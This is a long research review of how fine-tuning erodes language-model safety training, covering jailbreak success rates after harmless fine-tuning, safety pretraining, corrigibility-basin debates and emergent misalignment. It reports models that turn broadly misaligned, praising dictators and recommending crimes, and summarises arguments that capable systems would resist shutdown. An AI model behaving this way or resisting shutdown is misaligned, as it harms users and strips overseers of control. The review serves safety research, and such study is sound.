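Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more harmful, but it doesn't always. Training on a hundred maths problems made Qwen3 almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did. After training on the same problems with LoRA, the Llama model had a harmfulness score of only 1.10. Qwen3's learning rate was twice as high, which may explain part of the difference.

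To connect these scores to the geometry, Springer and colleagues calculated an *overlap score*, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. The score measures only where the weights ended up, so it would be just as high if training had moved along the sensitive directions from the first step. They did not measure γ or track the safety loss over time, so the t⁴ law remains untested.

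They did find that a few large eigenvalues dominate F, as the first part of the AIC requires. But they estimated F from 100 safe replies. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights the model has, so some of that concentration was guaranteed.

### Are the safety directions separate and sharp?

This is puzzling only if the directions in weight space that matter for safety matter little for other tasks. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights with the updates from training on maths problems and on harmful replies.

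Neither kind of update had more of its squared length in those directions than expected by chance. But keeping only that part of an update preserved more of the maths skill, and more of the harmfulness, than keeping an equally large random part. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed that part from an update produced by training on a mixture of maths and harmful replies, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together.

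These are directions of past movement, which need not be the directions of highest curvature, so the result doesn't refute the AIC. It does make the weakening of safety training less puzzling. If safety and ordinary skills depend on the same sensitive directions, fine-tuning on maths can affect refusals from the first step, even without curvature.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Before they added any safety training, the largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions, so the curvature was more concentrated for refusals. But further supervised fine-tuning on refusals made the refusal curvature about a hundred times smaller in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.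 Guo and colleagues conclude that this renewed sharpness disrupts the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

The sharpness could equally be a symptom of weaker refusals, because this measure of curvature, like the curvature of the DPO loss, falls as the model becomes more certain. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, with a refusal probability of p, the squared gradient of the refusal's log-probability with respect to the logit is (1 − p)². Learning the refusals well enough to raise p from 0.9 to 0.99 is therefore sufficient to cut this value a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, and partly unlearning them would reverse the drop. The test prompts also came from the safety training data, where refusals were most certain.

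The behavioural results are easier to interpret. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2% and scored 68.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had an ASR of 7.3% and scored 74.3%. All the fine-tuning data were ordinary instructions.

| Model and method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
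|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, sharpness-aware | 32.7% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Llama's MMLU scores suggest that fine-tuning damaged its general knowledge as well as its safety training. Training all the weights on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by 14 points, and training on 5,000 left it barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen is better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because it lost only about five points on MMLU while its ASR rose to 63.6%.

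Sharpness-aware training halved Qwen's attack success rate after fine-tuning on 100 examples but didn't reduce it after 5,000. If sharpness matters here, it affects how soon refusals fail more than whether they fail.

Guo and colleagues also picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Fine-tuning on these examples raised ASR from zero to 54.2% in a Llama model whose training had included 256 extra refusal examples, compared with 83.0% for random examples. This fits the idea that damage can occur without much initial overlap. But the selected examples may still have conflicted with safety, only less than the others did, and the experiment didn't measure their overlap with the high-curvature directions in the AIC.

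### A pull back towards pretraining

The elasticity explanation is based on the amount of data instead of the shape of the loss. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They consider one model that compresses a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together. They prove that when a little new data is added, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where k is the ratio of the pretraining dataset's size to the alignment dataset's size.

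Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If its safety data totaled 59 million tokens, k would be 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer spring stretches further.

The theorem is a poor model of safety training, though, because it ignores the order of the data. Suppose the pretraining text shows refusals to 10% of harmful requests, the safety data shows refusals to all of them, and there are 1,000 pretraining examples for every safety example. A model that matched this mixture would refuse about 10.1% of harmful requests. Real chat models refuse far more often because safety training came last.

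The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that they show a "normalised compression rate" rising for both datasets and interpret this as worse compression. They define that rate as a constant minus the code length per token, so a rise should mean *shorter* codes and better compression. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

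In the first experiment, they saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained later checkpoints on text from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on text from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so it may have been lower simply because earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

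The second experiment tested *rebound*, the prediction that more deeply aligned models revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies began safer but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

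Only the film-review task included DPO, and only in the reversal stage. The original alignment always used SFT, so these experiments don't show how refusals learned through preference training would rebound. Guo and colleagues' results also go against the prediction. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, a Llama model trained with about 10,000 extra refusal examples had an attack success rate of 59.6%, compared with 85.7% for a model trained with only 256.

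### Can reversion happen without a pull from pretraining?

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) later replicated the experiment with newer base models and SFT alone. Safety again fell quickly to its starting level when training was reversed, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Models trained to give bad advice also reverted quickly when they were then trained on good advice. Rapid reversal is therefore not limited to safety or to preference training.

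Huang and colleagues explain it without mentioning the volume of pretraining data. In the simplest version of their theory, a reply is a single token, and the model gives a safe one with probability p. Its own current probabilities then push p in proportion to

```
p(1 − p) · [ (1 − p)·C₋  −  p·C₊ ]
```

C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities among safe replies, and C₋ is the same sum among unsafe ones. A model with one fixed refusal has C₊ = 1, and a model with ten equally likely refusals has C₊ = 0.1. At p = 0.9 and C₋ = 0.1, the downward push is about eleven times as strong for the model with one refusal as for the model with ten.

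In the experiments, models that had learned one stock refusal did lose their safety faster than models with varied refusals, even when the later data were ordinary instructions. This gives developers a reason to vary the refusals they train on. However, the formula counts against the idea that deeper alignment always reverts faster. With one fixed refusal, the push is about eight times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.9, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks.

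Some evidence suggests that harmless fine-tuning moves models back towards their pretrained state. Bach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 ordinary examples, chosen by the size of their gradients. Examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 3.2% to 15.1%, while those near the median raised it to only 4.9%. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version, with a KL divergence of 0.51 compared with 0.68. But larger gradients tend to move a model further from its starting point anyway. When they checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights, Bach and colleagues found only modest correlations, of 0.18 to 0.41, in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

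A model also keeps some effects of safety training after its behaviour returns to the pretrained level. Huang and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before safety training with versions whose safety had risen and then fallen back to the same level. In one run, the average log-probability per token of the safe replies was −1.38 before safety training and −1.04 after 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal, which makes each token about 40% more likely on average. Models that had received more safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster.

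Guo and colleagues found that refusals were also easy to recover in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, and fifty did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Underspecification is a simpler explanation than either theorem. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, so a model can fit the data equally well whether or not it still refuses such requests. Adding a few safety examples makes the loss depend on refusals again, and the model still has most of what it needs to refuse.

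## How much depends on the model that safety training starts from?

If safety training stops at a solution close to where it began, a model's weaknesses should depend heavily on its base model. After safety training, copies of the same base model should fail on the same prompts, and different base models should fail on different ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tested this in October 2026 on 150 models of one billion parameters each, and the prediction largely held. But this doesn't show that safety training got stuck in a local optimum, because a model can inherit weaknesses from pretraining even if safety training reaches the exact optimum of its objective.

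### An experiment with 150 models

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each dataset. The researchers put each of the 75 base models through the same safety training twice, SFT on a mixture that included refusals and then DPO, changing only the order of the training examples. They then sampled 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

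Each model therefore has a profile of 3,212 failure rates, and the correlation between two profiles measures how far two models fail on the same prompts. After a correction for sampling noise, the average correlations were:

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same dataset, different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Different datasets and pretraining runs | 0.779 |

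The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. The profiles were so distinctive that the researchers could match every model to its twin among all 75 runs. With a random set of 50 prompts, they could do this 98% of the time.

Squaring the correlation between two models' profiles gives the fraction of the variation in one that the other predicts. This fraction is about 97% for twins, 66% for models that share only a dataset, and 61% for models that share neither a dataset nor a pretraining run. Most of the pattern is therefore common to all 150 models, which learned from the same safety examples and faced the same easy and hard prompts. The pretraining run explains most of the rest.

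Twins resemble each other because they share the same pretraining run, and sharing only the seed is not enough. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and the order of the text the same. Tiny differences in GPU arithmetic still changed the weights from the first step. After safety training, the original and the two reruns correlated with one another at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset than to the 0.985 for twins.

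### Which prompts fail, and how often

The dataset mattered more for how *often* a model failed. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. Both findings can hold because a correlation ignores the average level. Suppose three models have these failure rates on four prompts:

| | Model A | Model B, different dataset | Model C, same dataset as A |
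|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Prompt 2 | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Prompt 3 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt 4 | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Correlation with A | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In a hypothetical example, model B fails more often than model A but is weakest on the same kinds of prompts. Model C fails as often as A, but on a different mix of prompts. In the real experiment, changing the dataset mostly shifted the average failure rate, as with B. Changing the pretraining run also changed the mix of prompts that models failed on, as with C.

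The variance shares are very uncertain. Their 95% intervals run from 12% to 70% for the dataset, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the order of the examples, so the dataset may not have the largest share. The datasets' average failure rates also differed little, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its dataset's average by about as much. Comparing two datasets using one model from each ranked them incorrectly 23.4% of the time.

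All 25 datasets were ordinary pretraining collections that differed in their sources and filtering. The choice of dataset had little effect on which prompts fail, but we can't infer from this what deliberately safer pretraining data would do.

### Separate optima or inherited differences?

Pretraining seems underspecified by D'Amour and colleagues' seed test. On the main dataset, the three pretraining runs' losses on held-out text stayed within 0.01 of their average after the early steps, yet the resulting models had different weaknesses. Safety training looks much more predictable, since repeated runs from one base model reached nearly the same profile. This is a mild test, though, because only the order of the examples changed.

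The weights of different pretraining runs are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.0004. This is weak evidence that the runs reached different solutions, because swapping neurons within a layer also changes the weights without changing any output.

Measurements inside the models suggest that they learn similar ways to refuse. Each model's refusals depend on a direction in its internal activity, and the directions from different runs are nearly perpendicular. But after the researchers rotated one model's internal coordinates to match another's, one run's direction could largely replace the other's in 11 of 12 tests.

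The runs also differed in each prompt's value along this direction. When the researchers gave a model the values from another run, the correlation between the two models' profiles rose about 48% of the way to the level of twins. This result comes from only three pairs of models.

The global optimum of the preference objective would also preserve inherited differences, because it only rescales the reference model's odds of a harmful reply. Suppose one reference model gives the harmful reply to a prompt 20% of the time and another 5%. With β = 1 and a reward 1 point higher for the refusal, these rates fall to 8.4% and 1.9% at the optimum.

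DPO also compares each model with its own reference model, so models from two pretraining runs have different objectives during DPO. The correlations can't be evidence of a barrier between two solutions to the same objective, and inherited differences are a simpler explanation for them.

The experiment was also limited to models with at most one billion parameters. The gap between twins and models that shared only a dataset was somewhat larger at 150 and 300 million parameters, so it may shrink further in bigger models. Nearly all the models also had the same safety training, although replacing its safety examples on one dataset barely changed the gap (0.178 compared with 0.175).

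The models saw those safety examples during SFT and had no reinforcement learning, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that learn to refuse through RLHF. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and the researchers' correction lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. In their own labels for four models, twins still agreed more closely.

### Models that match until the next stage

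Ordinary safety tests may not reveal what a model retains from earlier training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, then gave all six the same SFT and DPO. The sources included ordinary web text, mathematics, and safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts.

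After SFT, the copies differed by only about one point on tests of refusal, instruction following and general ability. The DPO stage used general preference data and made the models refuse less, but the copy that had ended pretraining on safety text lost fewer of its refusals. The table gives the fall in refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests, in percentage points, averaged over three seeds:

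| Test | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

A test that counts refusals can miss differences in how firmly a model refuses. If one model refuses with probability 99% and another with probability 99.9%, they would score within about a point of each other on a few hundred requests. If later training then lowers the log-odds of refusal by 5 in both models, the first will refuse 40% of the time and the second 87%. This can't be the whole explanation here, because the safety-text copy refused slightly less often than the web-text copy after SFT.

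The same difference appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. The two copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and by 6.1 points in the safety-text copy.

The safety text worked better when it came last. In another comparison, two copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points on AdvBench, compared with 12.7 for the copy trained on it first.

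The 500 million tokens also gave less protection when they followed more pretraining. The average protection was 9.1 points after 49 billion other tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after four trillion. A developer who pretrains on trillions of tokens might therefore need billions of tokens of safety text, but nobody tested a final stage that large.

The benefit was narrower than it seems judging by the refusal rates alone. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' replies were. The final data evidently changed how long the habit of refusing lasted, but it did not clearly improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

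### Does safety in pretraining give a better start?

If models inherit weaknesses from pretraining, developers could try to build in safety at that stage. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models and a training set of 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and added lessons on why such requests are wrong. In the full method, they also marked harmful text with a special tag. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure discards continuations likely to lead to that tag.

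After safety tuning, all the models had attack success rates near zero. The differences appeared after a further round of harmless training on maths problems:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
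| Full method, with tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

The changes to the data roughly halved the attack success rate. The last drop, from 20.0% to 8.4%, also relies on a different way of generating text, so a better starting point for training doesn't fully explain it.

The smaller steps in the table are less certain. In the 150-model experiment, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points, so two models trained on the same data would typically differ by about five points by chance. This is only a rough guide to other models and tests, but the apparent harm from filtering is also five points and could be noise. The drop from 38.8% to 20.0% is much harder to explain by chance.

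But models can sometimes infer what filtering removes. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, and removed every training example that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm. Small models could still work out such answers from the remaining facts. After safety training and then harmless fine-tuning, 43.2% of attacks succeeded. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought this close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

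In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of safety data as Maini's group but varied when they introduced it. With ordinary text generation, models first given the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were often the safest. After maths training, a start at around 20% worked best. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, but the results did not consistently improve with the amount.

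A difference in what the models trained on last may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding from Lu and colleagues that safety text must come last. Sam and colleagues kept the safety data in the mixture once they had introduced it, so all their models were still training on it at the end of pretraining. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the copy that lost its protection had trained on 500 million tokens of web text after its safety text.

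### What survives later training?

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Maini, Sam and their colleagues as evidence that what a model learned in pretraining is hard to remove with later training. More recent comparisons support this for models' choices in moral dilemmas, but much less for refusals.

Li and colleagues inserted short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and in its SFT data. They trained a control model on the judgements only in SFT. Both models kept making the judgements under harmless fine-tuning. Under deliberately harmful fine-tuning, the control model soon stopped, while the model that had also learned them in pretraining continued for longer.

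But this protection depended on two measures by the model's provider, who mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the new data and prompted the model to begin with a judgement. Without them, attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tested the model from Maini and colleagues under harmful fine-tuning, and its attack success rate rose above 75%, or above 60% with the special search procedure.

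Stories about AI may have a more lasting effect on how a model behaves as an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use *alignment prior* to mean the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it that role. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's pretraining text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high.

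The test gave the model a scenario, such as designing its own successor, and a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. The ordinary base model preferred the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. On topics the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models went through the same SFT and DPO and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates on the original topics were 34% and 9%.

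Adding these documents only in the last 1% of base-model training had a similar effect to including them throughout pretraining. After SFT and DPO, the rate was 15.2% with the late addition and 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout.

But a worse start did not always lead to a worse result. Documents about *misbehaving* AI raised the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 51%, but after SFT and DPO this model chose it less often than the ordinary one did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

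These results come from one pretraining run per condition, although a gap of 25 points is probably too large to be chance. The test uses two-choice questions, so it measures stated preferences, not what a model would do as an agent. The added documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad example.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues made a more tightly controlled comparison, with models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on up to 500 billion tokens. They added short first-person comments that judged the text against a written set of values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in the final stage. All the models then had the same SFT.

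On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with comments throughout chose the risky action 19 points less often than the model with late comments. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. Against jailbreaks, late comments worked at least as well as comments throughout. The advantage on dilemmas largely disappeared when SFT used ordinary replies to the same prompts instead of replies written in the style of the comments.

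Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models did worse on the dilemmas, but those that had seen comments throughout pretraining still did better than the others. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and seeing comments from the start of pretraining did not clearly help the models keep refusing. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model.

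They also found that the model from Maini and colleagues refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models. When they applied their own SFT to its base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. Some of the original model's apparent robustness therefore came from a general tendency to refuse.

It is an open question whether the advantage on dilemmas would survive reinforcement learning. This matters because some developers now spend about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

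## Is broad good behaviour easy for training to find?

Tice and colleagues found that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI improved its choices even on topics the documents didn't cover. Developers can tolerate some gaps in their safety data if training usually extends good behaviour like this, but otherwise any gap could lead to a failure.

Researchers debated a version of this question for years before they could test it on language models, and the results so far are mixed. Broad *bad* behaviour can be easier for training to find than the narrow bad habit in the data. Good behaviour can also generalise, but it generalised much further when the training data included the reasons for it than when the data only included demonstrations.

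### The case for a broad basin

The optimistic side of the dispute goes back to *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017). Christiano calls an AI system *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed and keep control.

The argument assumes that the basics of corrigibility are easy to learn. A system doesn't need an accurate model of human values to predict that people want it to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie. The argument also assumes that a corrigible system will help with its own repair. Even if the system has only a rough model of its overseer's preferences, it can predict that the overseer would want that model to improve. When it helps to build a successor, it tries to pass on the overseer's actual preferences rather than its own inaccurate model of them.

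Many imperfect starting points would then lead to the same good outcome, which Christiano calls a broad *basin of attraction*. A small model shows the idea. Let eₙ be the size of the system's error about what people want after n rounds of development. Each round corrects a fraction c of the error and adds a new error d:

```
eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)·eₙ + d
```

With c = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error settles at d/c = 0.2, whether it starts at 0.05 or 0.9. Suppose a system stops cooperating when its error is above 1, so that c drops to zero. Its error then grows by 0.1 every round. The basin is therefore every error below 1, and a developer only has to start there for the error to settle at 0.2.

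Christiano admits that some small changes to a system would still move it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against ordinary robustness failures. Jailbreaks are failures of this kind, so they aren't direct evidence against the argument.

Gillen (2025) makes a better objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. In this picture, engineers improve a model's behaviour by finding and fixing faults, so the improvement stops when they can't see any more faults. Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it in. Tests on the lake quickly reveal leaks and drag, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Engineers can only prepare it for that with a good theory of how oceans differ from lakes, and AI developers don't have an equivalent theory.

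If tests in the small model can't detect a tenth of each round's new error, nobody corrects that tenth. The visible error settles at 0.18 and the test results look fine, but the hidden error grows by 0.01 a round, and the total error reaches 1 after about 82 rounds.

Gillen agrees that better tests and better tools for reading a model's internals would help a little, but expects the benefit to run out quickly and considers this approach almost certain to fail. Gillen bases that estimate on imagining flaws that could pass every test, and says this method could exaggerate the risk. The dispute is largely about how much of the error stays hidden, which nobody has measured.

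### The case that only capabilities have one

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, also describes a basin, but one that pulls systems towards competence. He argues that very different training tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A competent system could still have many different aims, and Soares sees no comparable pull towards the ones its developers want.

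Soares adds that competence works against safety training. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down, so a system that reasons better is more likely to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. His main analogy is human evolution, where natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. Humans didn't adopt that goal when they became able to reason about it, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

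*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) suggests why mistaken beliefs might be easier to correct than bad values. If a model wrongly learns that answers to logarithm problems usually start with the digit 2, a calculation that depends on a logarithm will eventually fail, and a capable model can trace the error. If training instead gives the model a slight desire to make users dependent on it, no calculation will fail as a result. The model may notice the desire, but it will judge it by the values it already has.

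The same essay argues that a well-meaning system may not get the best training score, since raters sometimes reward agreeableness more than sincerity. This problem is different from poor generalisation. It is closer to the earlier worked example, in which the reward model was wrong about one prompt and even the exact optimum kept the harmful reply.

The best reply to Soares is that people find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a dangerous virus can still oppose making one. A system that has learned such preferences could apply them to plans far beyond any its trainers could devise. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, attributes this argument to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. He also finds evolution a poor analogy for AI training, because developers can test a system before release and supervise it afterwards,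 which has no equivalent in evolution.

Byrnes thinks the answer depends on how much a system does alone. While people review each new idea, they can give feedback on the options it opens up. A system that generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them without help will create situations that nobody considered in training. Byrnes expects developers to eventually allow systems to work this way and is mostly pessimistic.

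It is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. Soares wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence. He also wrote that most of the warning evidence he expects has already appeared. He could change his mind if we gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify those levels.

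### Two meanings of "basin"

The safety basin that Peng and colleagues measured is a region of weights, but the basin in Christiano's argument is not. Nothing in a safety basin pulls the weights back after a change. Gradient descent does pull weights towards a minimum, but only of the loss the developer is using at the time.

Christiano's basin concerns how a system develops over time, including what its developers learn and do, so staying in it doesn't depend only on how far the weights move. A developer who replaces a model with one trained from scratch moves very far in weight space, but may stay in the basin if the old model reported its faults honestly. A tiny change to the weights, however, might be enough to stop a model from reporting faults and so take the system out of the basin.

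Fine-tuning experiments can test how training generalises from a few examples to new situations, which both sides make assumptions about. They can't show whether systems will correct themselves over many generations, or what happens after a leap in ability.

### When broad misbehaviour is the easier solution

The clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

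A model could instead have learned to write insecure code and changed nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why it doesn't. They looked for a narrow solution using bad medical advice, and found that ordinary fine-tuning and simple changes to the data didn't produce one. In the group's early runs, the results were roughly as follows:

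| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned replies to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 60% | 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a KL penalty on other subjects | up to 65% | 0% |

Diluting the bad advice enough to prevent broad misbehaviour also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The KL penalty worked because it directly penalised any change in the model's replies on other subjects. So a narrow solution exists, but the researchers needed the penalty to make training find it.

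They then compared the two solutions in three versions of the experiment. In one, they trained a single vector added to the model's internal activity, and in the other two, they trained LoRA matrices of different sizes.

A solution is more *efficient* if it reaches a lower loss with the same size of weight change. The researchers scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. The broad solution generally needed a smaller change to reach its best loss, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's best.

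*Stability* is how slowly the loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. They replaced a learned change x with

```
x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y
```

where y is random and perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the total length stays the same. At ε = 0.6, for instance, the new change keeps 80% of the original and adds noise 60% as long. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more.

Finally, the researchers took models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical data without the KL penalty. The models returned to the broad solution and became generally misaligned. A high barrier around the narrow solution would have kept them there, so that solution is probably not a local optimum of the ordinary loss. When the researchers added the KL penalty while training a model that had learned the broad solution, it eventually learned the narrow one.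 The current objective apparently determined which solution training reached, regardless of where the model started.

This result counts against the idea that bad behaviour comes from sharp or inferior minima. Training found the solution with lower loss and greater tolerance to noise, and that solution behaved worse. A developer who chose between these two models by training loss and flatness would choose the misaligned one.

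It is still unclear why the broad solution fits *medical* data better. The group's tentative explanation is that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that even rare errors add a lot to its loss. Suppose a broadly misaligned model gives the bad answer in the data a probability of 0.80 every time. Its average loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. Suppose a narrow model gives it 0.85 on 95% of questions, but only 0.01 on the 5% that it fails to recognise as medical. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.81, but its average loss is 0.38. But language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so it isn't obvious why the test would fail even 5% of the time.

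Pretraining offers a different explanation. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution was also more influential in the pretraining distribution, which suggests that the base model already had a concept of general misbehaviour. Strengthening that concept may take a smaller change than building a new rule with an exception for every other subject. This fits the view that models inherit their weaknesses from pretraining, but the outcome was still hard to foresee, as experts surveyed before the original results came out failed to predict them.

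### The search for a better-behaved minimum

If training on bad advice has several minima, some of them might do less damage to the model's other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find one by changing the *learning-rate schedule*, which sets the size of the training steps over the run. Large steps late in a run can move a model from one minimum to another. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

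Runs were compared in pairs to see whether the one with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score on unrelated questions. The *Max Score Difference* is the largest lead in alignment score among the pairs where it did. A large value would suggest a minimum that fits the data at least as well as another and does less harm.

The runs differed only slightly in alignment, and the differences shrank as researchers sampled more replies, which is what chance would produce. The largest gap among many pairs of runs will be above zero even if all the runs are equally aligned, and if that gap is only sampling noise, four times as many replies should roughly halve it. In most of the wider experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

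Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have ended at the same minimum, or at different minima that all cause broad misalignment. They didn't measure the loss between the final weights, so the null result doesn't show which happened. The schedule experiment also used only one model, one dataset and one fine-tuning method, so it covers a small part of the possible solutions.

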